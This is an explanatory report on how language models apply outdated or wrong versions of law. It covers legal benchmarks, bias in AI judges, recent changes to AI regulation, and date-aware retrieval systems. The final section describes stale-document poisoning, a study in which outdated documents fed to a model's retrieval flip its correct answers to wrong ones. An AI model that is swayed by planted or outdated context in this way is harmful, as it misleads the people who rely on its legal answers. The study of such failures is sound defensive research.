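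Where the law had not changed, the two runs differed by only 0.01 points. Where a section had been amended, scores were 0.25 points lower on average with the current text. The drop was 0.45 points in the 428 cases where the amendment changed the rule. In the 331 cases where only the wording had changed, scores did not drop, however long the edit.

A change in the law can be very small. Section 116 of Thailand's Bankruptcy Act used to protect certain good-faith buyers against "the two preceding sections". Since 1999 it has referred only to section 115, so it no longer protects them from having a transfer cancelled under section 114. A model that applies the current text to a purchase made in 1996 will therefore leave out a defence that the buyer had.

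Scores fell more, by 0.79 points, when the law had been repealed. In those cases there was no current text to give the model, so it had to work without the repealed section, and the loss mostly reflects that missing text. The loss is about what one would expect, since the same models gained between 0.8 and 2.4 points from having any legal text at all.

These losses are small compared with the German results, but the two studies selected their cases differently. Prior and colleagues kept only questions whose answers depend on the amendment. A Thai case counted as amended if any section the court relied on had changed, even one that mattered little to the verdict. On amended law, the models agreed with the court in 59.2 percent of answers when given the historical text and 57.6 percent when given the current text. Most of the gain from the historical text was in the quality of the reasoning.

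The models' citations were only slightly worse on the cases where the rule had changed. A combined measure of how completely and precisely they cited the court's sections fell by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The section number is usually the same in both versions of the law, so a test that checks only the number will not detect that a model has stated the wrong version.

Stronger models lost more points when given the wrong text. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, the best of the 13, lost 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law, while one of the weakest lost nothing on amended law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues infer that this penalty will grow as models improve, because a capable model builds its argument on the text it receives. That is plausible, but an even more capable model might recall the older text and reject the newer one. The researchers did not run this comparison on the leading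 proprietary models, so the question is open.

The 13 models could also search for the law themselves. When the search index contained the law in force on the decision date instead of current law, scores rose by 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law, though models that rarely or never searched gained nothing. The sections the court had used came up 48 percent of the time with the historical index and 40 percent with the current one.

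### Models released since mid-2026

The same group maintains a public ranking of 33 models on 500 Thai cases, which it keeps secret so nobody can train models on them. On 13 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 7.78 points when searching the law in force, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The table also includes OpenAI's best model, the best open-weight model and Muse Glimmer.

| Model | From memory | Searching the law in force | Given the court's sections |
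|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 6.64 | 7.68 | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.35 | 4.93 | 5.83 |

Claude Fable 5.1, working from memory, outscored every open-weight model that had the search tool. It invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited from memory, whereas a small Nvidia model invented 53 percent of its citations. Claude's result is much better than those of the models that Xu and colleagues tested, though the countries and tasks differ. But the check only establishes that a section exists, so a model could cite a real section and still state the wrong version of it.

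The ranking does not show how often these models choose the wrong version of the law. In two of its three settings, the software supplies the right version. In the third, the model must remember it, but the published scores do not separate cases where the law has changed from the rest. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* measures that choice directly, but the nine models in its main test are older than the top models in this ranking.

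Neither study measures how often models state outdated law when the law changed after their training cutoff. Running the 115 German questions on a current model would not measure this either, because the earliest amendments they cover date from late 2024 and newer models have been trained on later text. The questions are also public, so newer models may have been trained on them. Each generation of models therefore needs new questions about legal changes made after its training cutoff.

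General rankings of AI models are a poor guide to which ones state the right version of the law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared their results with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, knowledge and other skills. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models, but only 0.19 among the eight strongest. In the Chinese study, scores on three well-known reasoning tests correlated at less than 0.2 with accuracy on old-law cases. Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model running without extended reasoning, scored best on those cases in the main test, which gave no hints.

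### Can AI judges mark these answers?

Most of these scores come from AI judges, which may have learned the same outdated law as the models they mark. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges tend to follow their own knowledge when the reference answer contradicts it. Replacing the reference with one that matched what the judge had learned almost eliminated the problem. A judge that learned the signature requirement could therefore mark down a correct answer about the tenant's email, even when given a correct reference.

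Prior and colleagues checked for errors by having a legal expert independently score 192 answers. Agreement was strong overall, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It was highest, at 0.82, on the post-cutoff questions, where an outdated judge would probably do worst, so serious bias in the main result is unlikely. Agreement was lower on the questions about one older provision (0.70) and on whether an answer relied on the right provisions (0.55). Differences of a few points on those two measures mean little, especially since only one expert did the check.

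AI judges can also favour their own answers, which *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) called self-enhancement bias. Prior and colleagues avoided its most obvious form, since Gemini models wrote and marked the questions but did not answer them. In a separate test of case analysis by Xu and colleagues, the two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, also took the top two places. But their rankings were identical, so DeepSeek-R1 placed Gemini above itself. The judges of the Thai ranking come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and so do its seven highest-scoring models, which may simply be the best. Taking the median of the three marks limits any one judge's influence, and having Thai bar examiners mark a sample without seeing the models' names would show whether the judges were biased.

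A judge can also rely too heavily on its reference material. Shah and colleagues tested whether four models could detect citations of replaced documents, using internet technical standards instead of laws. For 24 replaced documents, they removed the replacement from the record they gave the judge, so the record listed the old document as in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 errors from the documents alone but only one when it also had the faulty record. GPT-5.5's count fell from 23 to nine. A judge could miss an error in a legal answer key in the same way.

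The answer keys of legal benchmarks go out of date. Of the 53 benchmarks that Akarajaradwong and colleagues audited, 44 cite statutes in their answers but only ten date every item. Their earlier Thai benchmark used the statutes of 2024. Two years later, 2.3 percent of its citations to the Civil and Commercial Code no longer matched the current text, including one to the section on the minimum age for marriage. A model that has learned the new law can lose marks on such a test. The audit claims that no benchmark grades which version of the law an answer uses, but the fourth criterion of Prior and colleagues is another exception. Five of the 14 benchmarks from 2026 record the version behind each answer, compared with one of the 20 from before 2024.

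### Plotting accuracy against the gap

A single post-cutoff score hides how quickly a model's answers go out of date. One can see this by calculating, for each question, the gap

g = a − c

where a is the date the amendment took effect and c is the model's training cutoff. One then groups the questions by gap, for example in steps of three months, and plots the share of correct answers in each group. Amendments from before the cutoff are on the left of zero and later ones on the right. The 115 German questions all fall on the right, and Prior and colleagues report them as one group.

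If training data thins out towards the cutoff, as the earlier news questions suggest, accuracy should begin to fall before the cutoff. How low it falls depends on the questions. It would approach 50 percent if the model guesses between two answers, and zero percent if it confidently applies the old rule to questions like the German ones. Refusals need a separate curve, because declining to answer is better than giving the old rule.

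The amendments in one group may be harder than those in another. Testing several models with different cutoffs on the same questions helps, because each question then appears at several gaps. The change to the tenant's objection, for example, is six months before a cutoff of July 2025 and eight months after one of May 2024. Differences in difficulty would not easily explain a sudden drop at a gap of zero in model after model. A gradual decline is harder to interpret, because differences between the questions and between the models could also produce it.

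Pairs of questions that differ only in their dates give a cleaner comparison. Suppose the tenant's email arrives on 20 December 2024 in one question and on 20 February 2025 in the other. The objection is invalid in December and valid in February. A model that always applies the old rule will answer "invalid" both times, and one that always applies the current rule will answer "valid" both times. Each gets one answer right, so giving credit only when both answers are right exposes both kinds of error. Random guessing would get both right only a quarter of the time.

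Shah and colleagues use such pairs, which they call date controls. In their pilot, one open model flagged almost every old citation, regardless of the question's date. It would have looked excellent if judged only by how many outdated citations it caught.

Researchers have measured such a decline in other kinds of text. Prior and colleagues cite Lazaridou and colleagues, who found that language models did worse on text written longer after their training period. They also cite FreshBench, a test built from dated research papers, news and Wikipedia edits, in which newer models were more capable overall but often declined faster on later material. The pattern may differ for legal amendments, since most sections of law do not change in a given year and a few change completely on one day.

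### From test scores to everyday questions

These figures don't measure how often a model's legal answers are outdated in everyday use. The German questions all concern amendments that decide the case. To estimate the everyday rate, one would multiply the error rate on such questions by the share of real questions that depend on a recent rule change. The German set also has just 115 questions, so a score of 40 percent has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

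None of these studies measured that share, but the older Thai benchmark allows a rough estimate. If each of its questions on the Civil and Commercial Code relied on one citation, about 2.3 percent would have relied on text that had changed after two years. A model that got three quarters of those wrong, about the rate for Claude Sonnet 3.7 without tools, would give an outdated answer to fewer than 2 percent of the questions. The figure would be even lower if some amendments changed only the wording.

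Other fields of law change faster. In the same benchmark, 72 percent of the sections cited in tax questions had been amended at some time, compared with 25 percent of the cited sections of the code. People also have more reason to ask about a rule around the time it changes, as a landlord would with a new deposit limit, so the share of real questions that depend on recent changes is probably higher than the share of sections that changed.

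## What do models get wrong about the regulation of AI itself?

The law on AI changes faster than most areas of law. The European Union postponed the strictest duties in its AI Act six days before many of them were due to apply, and Colorado replaced its AI statute before it took effect. Companies that build or use AI often ask a chatbot about these rules, and the chatbot may have learned the rules from text written before the changes.

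### Six rules and what became of them

The last column of the table gives the expected, not measured, answer from a model that works from memory and whose training data ended before the change.

| Rule | Earlier text | What changed, and when | Expected answer from an older model (not measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: duties for high-risk systems | Apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products | An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Old date: "The duties have applied since August 2026" |
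| EU AI Act: banned practices | Eight bans | The same amendment added two, which apply from 2 December 2026 | Missed amendment: a list of eight |
| US executive order on AI of October 2023 | Developers of the most powerful models must report safety test results to the government | President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 | Revoked order: "Developers must report their results" |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Takes effect in February 2026 | Colorado postponed it to 30 June 2026, then replaced it on 14 May 2026 with a law effective 1 January 2027 | Old date and repealed duties: "Annual impact assessments are due from 2026" |
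| California's law on frontier AI | SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down | The governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a different bill, SB 53, in September 2025 | Draft taken for law: "California requires a shutdown capability" |
| New York's RAISE Act | The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 | The governor signed it in December 2025 on condition of amendments, which followed in March 2026; effective 1 January 2027 | Draft taken for law: the wider duties and heavier penalties of June 2025 |

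Five of the six rows involve a change after February 2025, when Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge ends. The sixth involves the revocation of the executive order, which came only a few weeks before that date.

### Old dates in the AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices outright and imposes duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone systems for tasks such as recruitment or credit assessment, and AI in products such as medical devices. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of the high-risk duties were to apply only two years later. By 2026 the national authorities and the technical standards that companies needed were late, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, moved the dates.

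For two years, "2 August 2026" was the correct answer, and law firms, consultants and officials repeated it. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, March 2026) lists eight bans and gives August 2026 to August 2027 as the period when the high-risk rules take effect. Both statements were right at the time but are now out of date. The paper is still online, where future models can learn from it.

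The change of date also affects which products the duties cover. Under Article 111 of the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. A recruitment tool first sold in October 2026 would have missed the exemption under the old dates and had to meet every duty from the start. Under the new dates it qualifies, because it goes on sale more than a year before the duties begin in December 2027, and the company can keep selling identical copies after that. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

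A model that has learned only that the EU "delayed the AI Act" can also make the opposite mistake and assume the whole Act is on hold. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an unofficial information site, points out that nothing already in force was rolled back. The Omnibus also added two bans, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material and on those that produce intimate images of people without their consent.

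One of the new deadlines depends on when a product was launched. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply, but systems launched from 2 August onward get no extra time. A model that gives everyone the December date makes an error much like recency bias, since it applies a new rule to cases the rule doesn't cover.

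### Drafts, delays and a revoked order in the United States

Colorado's statute has had three effective dates. Governor Polis signed it in May 2024 with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), the legislature could agree in its 2025 special session only to postpone the law from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the law in court, and the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April 2026. Three days later, LawFuel reports, a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) confirms that the 2024 Act will never take effect.

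The replacement also changes what the law requires. The old Act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and required annual impact assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops both requirements but keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping. A model that knows only about the postponement would correct the date but still describe the old requirements.

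In New York, the bill and the final law are both called the RAISE Act. The legislature passed the bill, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, in June 2025. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul then proposed to replace nearly all of it with the wording of California's SB 53. Legislators negotiated some stricter provisions back in, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they narrowed the group of developers covered and reduced the penalties.

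So for three months, the signed text differed from the agreed text. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an encyclopedia article from early 2026, describes the law as the article's editors expected it to work once the amendments passed, although these were still in committee. That description proved more useful than the signed text, but a model trained on both would have little basis for identifying which was law.

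The federal order of October 2023 is the simplest case because it was revoked in full on a single day. But if someone asks whether a developer had to report its safety tests in mid-2024, the answer "no, the order has been revoked" is wrong, because the order was still in effect then.

### Why a draft may be remembered better than the statute

People write most about a rule while they can still influence it. SB 1047 divided the AI industry for much of 2024, prompting open letters, newspaper columns and public statements from the large AI companies. Much of this writing described the bill's duties in the present tense. The earlier findings on famous court cases suggest that a model better remembers what it has read more often and in more ways. If so, it may know the duties in SB 1047 better than those in SB 53.

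But the veto was also front-page news, so a model asked directly about SB 1047 will probably answer correctly that it failed. The mistake seems more likely when someone asks what California requires of AI developers without naming a bill. No published study appears to have compared models' recall of the two bills, so this remains a hypothesis.

In New York and the EU, the law keeps its name when its content changes, which makes the older text harder to recognise. Several drafts may also circulate at once. A working version of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the draft of the Omnibus, ran to 228 pages in May. Its parallel columns set out four texts in legal language, only one of which became law: the Commission's proposal, the negotiating positions of the Parliament and the Council, and the draft agreement.

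The way the changes are published adds to the problem. EUR-Lex, the EU's official database, lists the 2024 Act and the Omnibus as separate documents. The original Act still contains the old dates, and the Omnibus consists largely of instructions to replace or insert points, so a reader has to combine the two to get the current rule.

Lawyers publish marked-up versions for this purpose, but these can become garbled when software converts them to plain text for training. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows deleted words in red and added words in green. When the colours are lost, the old and new wording run together. One sentence contains the word "appliesy", and the definition of a safety component combines the old and new wording in a single sentence.

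### Tests of chatbots on the AI Act

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, November 2026) comes closest to testing everyday questions. The researchers wrote 110 open questions on the AI Act and put them to eight systems. Five were assistants that companies or researchers had built for such questions. The other three were general-purpose: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with web search, GPT-5.5 with retrieval from the Act's text, and an unnamed model with built-in search, released in early 2025. GPT-5.4 checked each answer for up to five required points. The company regenold, where the researchers work, paid for the study.

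GPT-5.5 covered every required point on about 89 percent of the questions in both settings. The best specialised assistant reached 90 percent and the weakest 63 percent. In a second round, the user responded to each first answer by saying it was probably wrong and asking again. The better systems' scores changed only slightly.

These figures do not measure outdated answers, because the researchers based the answer key on the law as of 1 May 2026 and left out the Omnibus. A model without knowledge of the Omnibus was therefore at no disadvantage. The instructions to the three general-purpose systems did not specify a date for the law, so a system that found the amended Act online could have lost marks for a current answer.

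Several of the questions that the systems found hardest concern provisions that the Omnibus has since changed:

- One asks whether an industrial robot with an AI safety module needs a separate assessment under the AI Act. The key relies on Article 43, but the Omnibus moved machinery to a list of products to which that article does not apply. The Commission is to write the AI requirements into the machinery rules instead.
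- Another asks when a provider may process sensitive personal data to detect bias under Article 10(5). The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, in a new Article 4a.
- A third asks whether the Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. For most of them the answer depends on later design changes. A major redesign in January 2027 would have triggered the duties under the old dates but does not under the new ones.

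The recorded failures had other causes. Models most often failed a question about software that removes duplicate records for a high-risk use. The expected answer was a clear "no", and the judge rejected "not necessarily" in 45 of 48 judgments. Virgolin and colleagues concede that this may reflect the annotator's preference. "Not necessarily" is also the more careful answer, since such software is still high-risk if it profiles people, an exception that appears in their own prepared test conversation.

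The questions are public, so someone could mark new answers against two keys, one for the law of May 2026 and one for the law today. Counting the answers that match only the old key would give the missing error rate.

Other tests leave the same gap. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 120 invented extracts from companies' technical documentation and asked how likely the AI system described in each was to comply with a particular article. On a five-point scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median legal expert in all but seven cases. But the researchers supplied the text of the article, so the models did not have to remember it. All five articles impose high-risk duties that the Omnibus postponed. So even when a model correctly judges that a system falls short of Article 10, a reader could wrongly conclude that the company is already breaking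 the law.

Davvetas and colleagues defined four risk levels from their own reading of the Act and had a language model write 339 scenarios across them. Their system classified the prohibited and high-risk scenarios well, scoring 0.87 and 0.85 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and completeness. They based the prohibited scenarios on Article 5 as it stood before the two new bans, so the set can't be used to test whether a system's answers reflect them.

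### When someone relies on the answer

The harm from an outdated answer depends on whether it overstates or understates a company's obligations. A company that believes the high-risk duties already apply will pay for assessments earlier than it has to, or may hold back a product unnecessarily. Marino and colleagues cite an estimate of EUR 7,500 per system for an assessment, which a large company can absorb more easily than a small one. A company that relies on the old list of eight bans risks more, because the Act's fines for prohibited practices go up to EUR 35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The new bans also cover image generators that were not designed to produce the banned material, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. A provider using the old list might not install those safeguards by 2 December 2026.

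A compliance team can't tell from an answer's style whether it is complete. In the test by Virgolin and colleagues, the tone was rated professional and clear in 99 percent of judgments, including for the assistant that missed required points on more than a third of the questions.

An official chatbot can also give outdated answers. Austria's telecommunications regulator, RTR, runs a public chatbot on the AI Act. RTR's *RAG Chatbot* describes a version of it from before the Omnibus. The chatbot answers only from the Act and RTR's own guidance, which its developers split into passages and indexed in advance. They checked its answers against a fixed pool of questions and reference answers. After an amendment, staff have to update both the index and the pool. If they update only the index, correct new answers will fail the check. RTR's *AI Act Chatbot* describes the answers as initial assistance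 without legal consequences, so a company that follows an outdated answer bears the risk.

When an agent relies on an outdated rule, its users may not see it. Suppose a lender in Colorado set up an agent in 2025 to prepare for the 2024 Act. The agent listed every tool that was a "substantial factor" in a credit decision, scheduled annual impact assessments and drafted notices to customers. The new law instead covers tools that "materially influence" such decisions, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains, and requires no impact assessments. Unless someone revises the list, the agent will keep producing unnecessary assessments and may omit notices that the new law requires, which could bring penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Switching to a newer model would not necessarily help, because the old rule is now in the lender's calendar and templates, and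 the agent may never check the law again.

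## Can retrieval give a model the law in force?

Retrieval can supply an amendment that parliament passed after a model's training. It seems to reduce errors without removing them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries, and another in which general-purpose models did so at least 58 percent of the time. These figures count outdated law along with other kinds of error. In his survey of legal search systems, de Martim argues that retrieval has shifted the typical mistake from inventing citations to citing real documents from the wrong date or without the context that gives them meaning.

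### A date-aware search in five steps

*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) explains the problem using France's corporate tax rate, which is set by Article 219 of the French tax code. The standard rate was 33 1/3 percent in 2018, 31 percent in 2019, 28 percent in 2020 and 26.5 percent in 2021, and it has been 25 percent since 2022. Suppose an accountant asks in October 2026 which standard rate applied to a company's financial year from July 2018 to June 2019.

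1. **Extract the as-of date.** The question mentions two dates, and the accountant typed it on a third. The rate depends on when the financial year opened, so the as-of date is 1 July 2018. A program that picked the last date in the question would look up the rate for 2019.
2. **Identify the statute.** The accountant didn't mention article 219, so the software has to find it from words such as "corporate tax" and "standard rate".
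3. **Discard versions not valid on that date.** Each version in the database has a start date and, unless it is still current, an end date. The software keeps a version if start ≤ d < end, where d is the as-of date. For article 219, the text with the rate of 33 1/3 percent remains.
4. **Rank the rest.** Many other tax provisions were also in force in July 2018. The software sorts them by relevance and passes the best few to the model.
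5. **Answer from the text.** The model reads the rate and replies "33 1/3 percent". It should also name the article and the version, so that the accountant can check them.

Some systems swap steps 2 and 3, filtering the whole database by date before they search it. Either way, the filter only compares dates, while step 1 requires some knowledge of tax law. The filter works only if the version in force on the as-of date governs the case. Backdated changes and transitional clauses can make a different version apply, so someone has to record them in the database.

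### Why ordinary search returns the wrong version

Most retrieval systems search by similarity of meaning. A small model converts every passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The software converts the question in the same way and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's.

Embedding search works well for telling a tax rule from a building rule, but successive versions of an article often differ only by a single rate or threshold, so their embeddings are almost the same. Adding "in 2018" to the question does little to separate them. Searching for the article number doesn't help either, because every version of article 219 has the same number. Many databases also hold only the current text, so a search can't find the 2018 version.

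Cymbler and colleagues assembled the history of French tax legislation to show the scale of the problem. Their collection has 32,436 versions of articles, with start dates from 1938 to 2031. The latest dates belong to provisions whose entry into force parliament has deferred. The main tax code alone has had 3,696 articles, averaging 5.7 versions each. Article 81, on tax-exempt income, has had 94 versions.

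A search engine could prefer newer documents. That would help a tenant who asks about last spring's amendment, but it would push the answer to the accountant's question towards 25 percent. The search engine could even return a version of a law that parliament has passed but that isn't in force yet.

### FiscalQA Pro: the same article in two versions

Cymbler and colleagues then built a benchmark, FiscalQA Pro, to measure how much the choice of version matters. Its 209 scored questions are about figures such as allowances, thresholds and tariffs in 33 articles of the tax code, as they stood on dates between 1989 and 2025. Under the strict measure, an answer counts as correct only if it names the right article and gives the exact figure for that date. A program checks both by matching text and numbers, which avoids the risk that an AI judge would rely on outdated knowledge.

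Eleven models answered the questions in four settings. In the first, they worked from memory. In the second, they received the right article in its current version, and in the third, in the version for the date in the question. In the fourth, a search system had to find both the article and the version. The table gives the percentage of strictly correct answers for four of the models and the average for all eleven.

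| Model | From memory | Current text | Right version supplied | Versioned search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0 | 8.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4 | 0.5 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 0.5 | 99.5 | 95.2 |
| Average of eleven | 3.0 | 2.7 | 99.1 | 98.3 |

The first two columns are low by design. The researchers dropped every question that any model in their screening answered from memory in four attempts. They also dropped all but one of the questions whose answer still appears in the current text, and kept that one as a check. A model given the current text could therefore answer the others only by remembering the old figure or working back to it. Cymbler and colleagues acknowledge this. The 2.7 percent is not an estimate of how often a tax adviser's software would fail, because many real questions concern current law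 or rules that haven't changed.

The change from the second column to the third is more informative. Only the version of the article differed, and average accuracy rose from 2.7 to 99.1 percent, so the questions were answerable and the models could read the statute. This result is unsurprising, since the answer is a number printed in the text, which even the fairly small Gemma model could copy.

Finding the text was harder. The search system indexed the first, middle and last versions of each article, and combined similarity search with word matching to pick the five most relevant articles. It then looked up the right version of each by date, so the similarity search never had to tell versions apart. The system failed to retrieve the right version for only two questions, both about article 1417.

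This search was easier than it would be in practice because 175 of the 209 questions contain the article number, and each has one clear date. The accountant's question has no article number and more than one date. The researchers also excluded four questions about a ceiling that the administration adjusts every year by an official index and publishes outside the code. A database of statutes doesn't contain such a figure, even if its versions are carefully dated.

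Cymbler, the lead author, works for Talia, a tax-AI company in Paris. The search system is proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the search, but they can check the marking because the team released the questions, the dated texts and the models' answers. The German tests of date-filtered retrieval, described earlier, support the same conclusion, though accuracy there was lower, perhaps because those questions required a legal conclusion rather than a figure.

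### LegalSearch-R1: teaching an agent to search by date

In the French system, the software applies the date after the search. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, instead trained a model to include the date in its searches. Their agent, LegalSearch-R1, uses Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It can search the web, read web pages and query a database of 16 major Chinese statutes in all their historical versions.

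Each article in that database has a validity window, the period during which it was legally effective. When the agent sends a query, a second language model extracts the dates, article numbers and legal keywords from it. The software removes provisions whose window doesn't overlap the dates and ranks the rest in three ways. One list ranks them by exact keywords and another by embeddings. The third uses BM25, a formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. The software then merges the lists by reciprocal rank fusion:

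score(d) = 3 / (60 + r₁) + 2 / (60 + r₂) + 1 / (60 + r₃)

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the positions of provision d in the keyword, embedding and BM25 lists. A provision in third place on all three lists scores 6/63, or 0.095. One that comes first for keywords but twentieth on the other two scores 3/61 + 3/80, or 0.087. The constant 60 keeps the gaps between neighbouring positions small, so a provision that does fairly well everywhere can beat one that tops a single list.

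The formula doesn't include the date, so if the filter lets the wrong version through, the ranking won't put it lower for its date. This can easily happen when a query gives only a year, because the software expands "2024" to the whole year. If an article changed on 1 July 2024, both versions overlap that period and pass the filter.

The agent learned to use these tools through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it what to write. It attempted each training question eight times, searching and reasoning each time. An attempt normally earned one point for a correct final answer and zero otherwise, and training made the steps in the better attempts more likely. Fan and colleagues also made larger adjustments where the model was most uncertain. They expected these places to include the decision whether to put a date in a query.

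Of the 3,584 training questions, 2,104 mention a specific year. No part of the reward depended on adding dates to queries, but the number of dated queries rose from about 100 to more than 250 during training. On the test questions for the same kinds of task, the agent made 502 dated queries, while other search agents with the same base model made between 97 and 227.

### What the training achieved

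The search agent LegalSearch-R1 averaged 55.9 points out of 100 on seven legal tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model answering without search, averaged 50.6, and the best of the other search agents averaged 39.2. But most of the lead over DeepSeek comes from one task, reciting an article of law as it stood on a given date. LegalSearch-R1 scored 96.7 on that task, measured by textual overlap, and DeepSeek scored 63.3. On the other six tasks, LegalSearch-R1 averaged 49.1 and DeepSeek averaged 48.4. LegalSearch-R1 could look up the articles and DeepSeek couldn't, so the recitation score mainly shows that a dated database contains the right text.

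The agent scored 63.7 on six kinds of professional examination it had not trained on, below DeepSeek's 66.4 but well above its base model's 49.6. Fan and colleagues also trained a variant without the statute database, which received less reward by the end of training (0.469 instead of 0.561). That variant lacked both the statutory texts and the date filter, so the comparison doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

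In the recitation task, models without the database recited the 2021 and 2022 versions of the law best and did worse on both older and newer ones. The task used provisions of Chinese criminal law and of criminal and civil procedure that law students had identified as changing substantially across 13 amendment versions between 2000 and 2025. Fan and colleagues describe 2021 and 2022 as close to the models' training cutoffs, but some of the models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, came out in 2025 and probably have later cutoffs. The models may instead have done best on the newest versions that people had already written a lot about, which would fit the earlier evidence that models know less about the period just before their cutoff.

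One of their worked cases also shows the limits of the filter. A couple left a handwritten will from 2001, a notarised will from 2002 and an audio recording from 2004, and both died in 2004. Under the Inheritance Law of the time, a recording could not override a notarised will, but under the Civil Code, which replaced that law in 2021, the most recent will prevails. The agent put "2004" in its queries and correctly chose the notarised will.

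Fan and colleagues' log shows that the database returned two articles of the Civil Code along with the old law, although they credit the date filter with returning the old law instead of the Civil Code. One of the two articles was marked as effective from 2021. The agent therefore had to choose the right law from mixed results, and a model worse at using dates might have chosen the Civil Code.

### Fetching a version from a graph

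A filter followed by a ranking still leaves the model with a list of candidates. *Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (de Martim, 2025) instead proposes storing legal texts in a graph, a database of entities and the links between them. The statute, each article or paragraph, and each dated version of its text are separate entities. Article 219 would be a single permanent entity with links to its text for 2018, its text for 2019 and so on.

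In *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025), de Martim specifies how a language model should query such a graph. The model may use similarity search to work out which provision the user means. It then calls a fixed function with the provision's identifier and a date, and the same call to the same database always returns the same text. De Martim doesn't let the model write its own database queries, because a query that omits the date filter can run without an error and return law from the wrong period. The system logs every call, so a lawyer can see which version the answer used.

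A graph also records where a provision belongs. Article 150 of Brazil's Constitution contains an item about "religious entities and temples of any cult". The item names these organisations, but the prohibition that protects them is in the article's opening words and the item above. An ordinary search may return the item alone, but a graph can also supply the surrounding text and the amendment that produced the current wording.

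Such a system can still be consistently wrong. If the database lacks an amendment, every call will return the superseded text. If the model reads the accountant's question as one about 2019, it will pass a valid date to the function and receive the wrong rate. De Martim accepts both limits. He confines the uncertainty to interpreting the question, finding the provision and writing the answer, and says the rest depends on a correct and complete graph.

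He offers a design but no benchmark results. Cymbler and colleagues contend that an index of dated versions is enough, and their results support this for figures in a single article. A graph may be worth the extra work when the answer depends on how several provisions fit together, but no one seems to have tested both designs on the same questions. Both need dated official texts, which Cymbler and colleagues obtained from Légifrance, the French government's legal database.

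### When the retrieved text contradicts the model's memory

Retrieval can make an answer worse if the search returns an outdated text on a point the model would otherwise get right. The model should rely on the retrieved text when its training data predates an amendment, but on its training when that is current and the retrieved text is outdated. It may be unable to distinguish these cases from a single question.

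*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) summarises the main ways researchers have studied such conflicts. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped the names in passages, Xie and colleagues (2024) used coherent evidence for a wrong answer, and Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) built a benchmark of conflicts. These studies found that incorrect text can override an answer that a model would otherwise get right. Outdated law is harder in one respect, because the text is genuine and may still apply to older facts.

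Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 questions whose official answers have changed, 100 of them about law and the rest about medicine, software and the policies of online platforms. One change they cite is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies under the *Chevron* doctrine. They first asked each model the questions without any documents. They then repeated the questions it had answered correctly, this time with one outdated document, and counted how many answers became wrong.

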